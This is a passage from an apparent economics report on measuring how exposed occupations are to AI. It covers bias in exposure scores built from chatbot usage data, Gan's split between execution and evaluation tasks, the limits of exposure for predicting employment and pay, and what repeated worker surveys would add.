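Scores based on recorded use depend on who uses the product. Yin and Ogut (2026), in *Who Uses AI?*, report that computer and mathematical occupations account for 3.4 percent of American workers but 32 percent of consumer conversations with Claude and 52 percent of those through business accounts. Food preparation workers are 8.8 percent of the workforce and produce 0.7 percent of conversations.

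Researchers rebuilt Anthropic's exposure score ten times, changing only the source of the conversations, to test whether that source affects the results. They used several releases of consumer and business data from Claude, plus data from Microsoft Copilot. With each version, they used 13.1 million survey records from 2015 to 2024 to estimate how employment changed after 2022 in more exposed occupations. The size of the estimate varied by a factor of 1.9, and consumer and business data from Claude gave estimates with opposite signs.

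They then corrected for each occupation's presence on the platform, dividing its score by

representation = share of conversations / share of employment

For computer and mathematical workers, the ratio in consumer Claude data is 32 / 3.4, or about 9.4. The correction reduced the estimated employment effect by 42 percent with Copilot data and by 93 percent with Claude data, leaving an effect indistinguishable from zero in the Claude data.

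The correction may remove too much. Programmers may use Claude more than cooks do partly because it can do more of their work, and in that case some of the difference in use reflects real exposure. The correction also can't adjust for which people within an occupation use AI, or for which tasks they bring to it. Even so, the result changes sign between two products from one company, so it is not a safe basis for a claim about the labor market.

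Unrepresentative sources are an old problem too. Two thirds of the workplaces studied for the DOT's 1977 edition were factories, far more than their share of employment. Now a price change or product launch can also alter the mix of users from one data release to the next.

### Gan's split between execution and evaluation

All these scores leave out what the worker does once AI has produced a draft. Gan separates execution, which is producing a first version, from evaluation, which is judging whether it is correct and fit for use. This differs from the distinction between routine and nonroutine tasks, because execution can be nonroutine, as in complex surgery, and evaluation can be routine, as in checking a document against a fixed standard.

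Suppose a job has six execution tasks that take an hour each and four evaluation tasks that take half an hour each. If AI reduces the human time spent on execution by 10 percent, total hours fall from 8 to 7.4, or by 7.5 percent. In a job with four execution tasks and six evaluation tasks, the same 10 percent cut in execution time reduces total hours by 5.7 percent. Two occupations with equal AI exposure can lose different amounts of work.

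Gan used an AI model to score 19,265 O\*NET tasks from 0 for pure evaluation to 100 for pure execution, then had four people score a random sample of 200. The model's scores correlated at 0.81 with the average of the four people's scores. The people differed from one another by about 24 points on a typical task, so the boundary between evaluation and execution is no clearer than the one between routine and nonroutine work.

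Employment grew more slowly in white-collar occupations with a higher execution share, but this pattern began before generative AI. The table shows how much more slowly employment grew each year in occupations whose execution share was 10 percentage points higher.

| Period | Slower growth, percentage points a year |
|---|---|
| 2012–2016 | 0.9 |
| 2016–2019 | 1.4 |
| 2019–2022 | 1.0 |
| 2022–2025 | 1.4 |

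Gan found no significant change after 2022. The test could detect only a change of about 0.9 points or more, roughly as large as the relationship itself, so it could easily have missed a modest effect of AI. Most of the pattern comes from differences between broad families of occupations, such as office support and healthcare. Comparing occupations within the same family reduces the estimate for 2019 to 2025 by about four fifths and leaves it statistically insignificant.

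Fixed task lists and occupational averages limit these measures as they did those based on the DOT. Gan repeated the scoring with O\*NET's 2026 task lists and got almost the same results as with the 2021 lists (a correlation of 0.996), so the ranking doesn't depend on which edition a researcher uses. Jobs may still have changed in ways the lists miss, because O\*NET updates them slowly and gives everyone in an occupation the same tasks.

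### Why exposure does not predict jobs or pay

Even a perfect exposure score would not be enough to predict whether employment will rise or fall. Suppose AI halves the time needed for tasks that take up 40 percent of an occupation's hours. Each unit of output then needs 20 percent less labor. If lower prices lead customers to buy 25 percent more, employment stays the same. It rises if they buy more than that and falls if they buy less, but the exposure score is the same in all three cases.

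AI's effect on pay is just as uncertain, because it depends on whether AI takes over the easy or the difficult tasks and on which workers leave the occupation. Gan found that between 2019 and 2025, white-collar occupations with an execution share 10 percentage points higher had about 7 percent lower employment growth and about 1 percent higher wage growth. The data cannot show whether wages grew faster because workers became scarcer, their jobs became harder or the lowest-paid workers left.

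### What a repeated worker survey would add

A survey like Germany's would include people who do not use AI, who do not appear in records of AI conversations. It could also follow the same occupation over time and show whether bookkeepers who use AI drop tasks, check its output or take on new work.

The British Skills and Employment Surveys asked workers about the same kinds of activities in 2017 and in 2023–24, and the later wave also covers their use of AI. Henseke and colleagues used these data to test their AI exposure score. For a randomly chosen AI user and nonuser, the user has the higher score about 72 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance.

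They also found that average exposure rose by 4.5 percentile points between the two waves, almost entirely because people moved into more exposed occupations rather than because the content of jobs changed. For computers, by contrast, Spitz-Oener found change within occupations. But the later wave came early in the spread of generative AI, which 36 percent of British workers said they used at work by early 2026. The 44 activities also account for only about a third of working hours, so the survey could miss much of any change.

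The later wave of the British survey covers 5,784 workers, too few to track most occupations in detail. The ranking of research and development managers as the most exposed occupation rests on 18 people. A survey of 25,000 would be much better, but it would need new questions about how long each task takes, whether AI produces the first version and who checks it.
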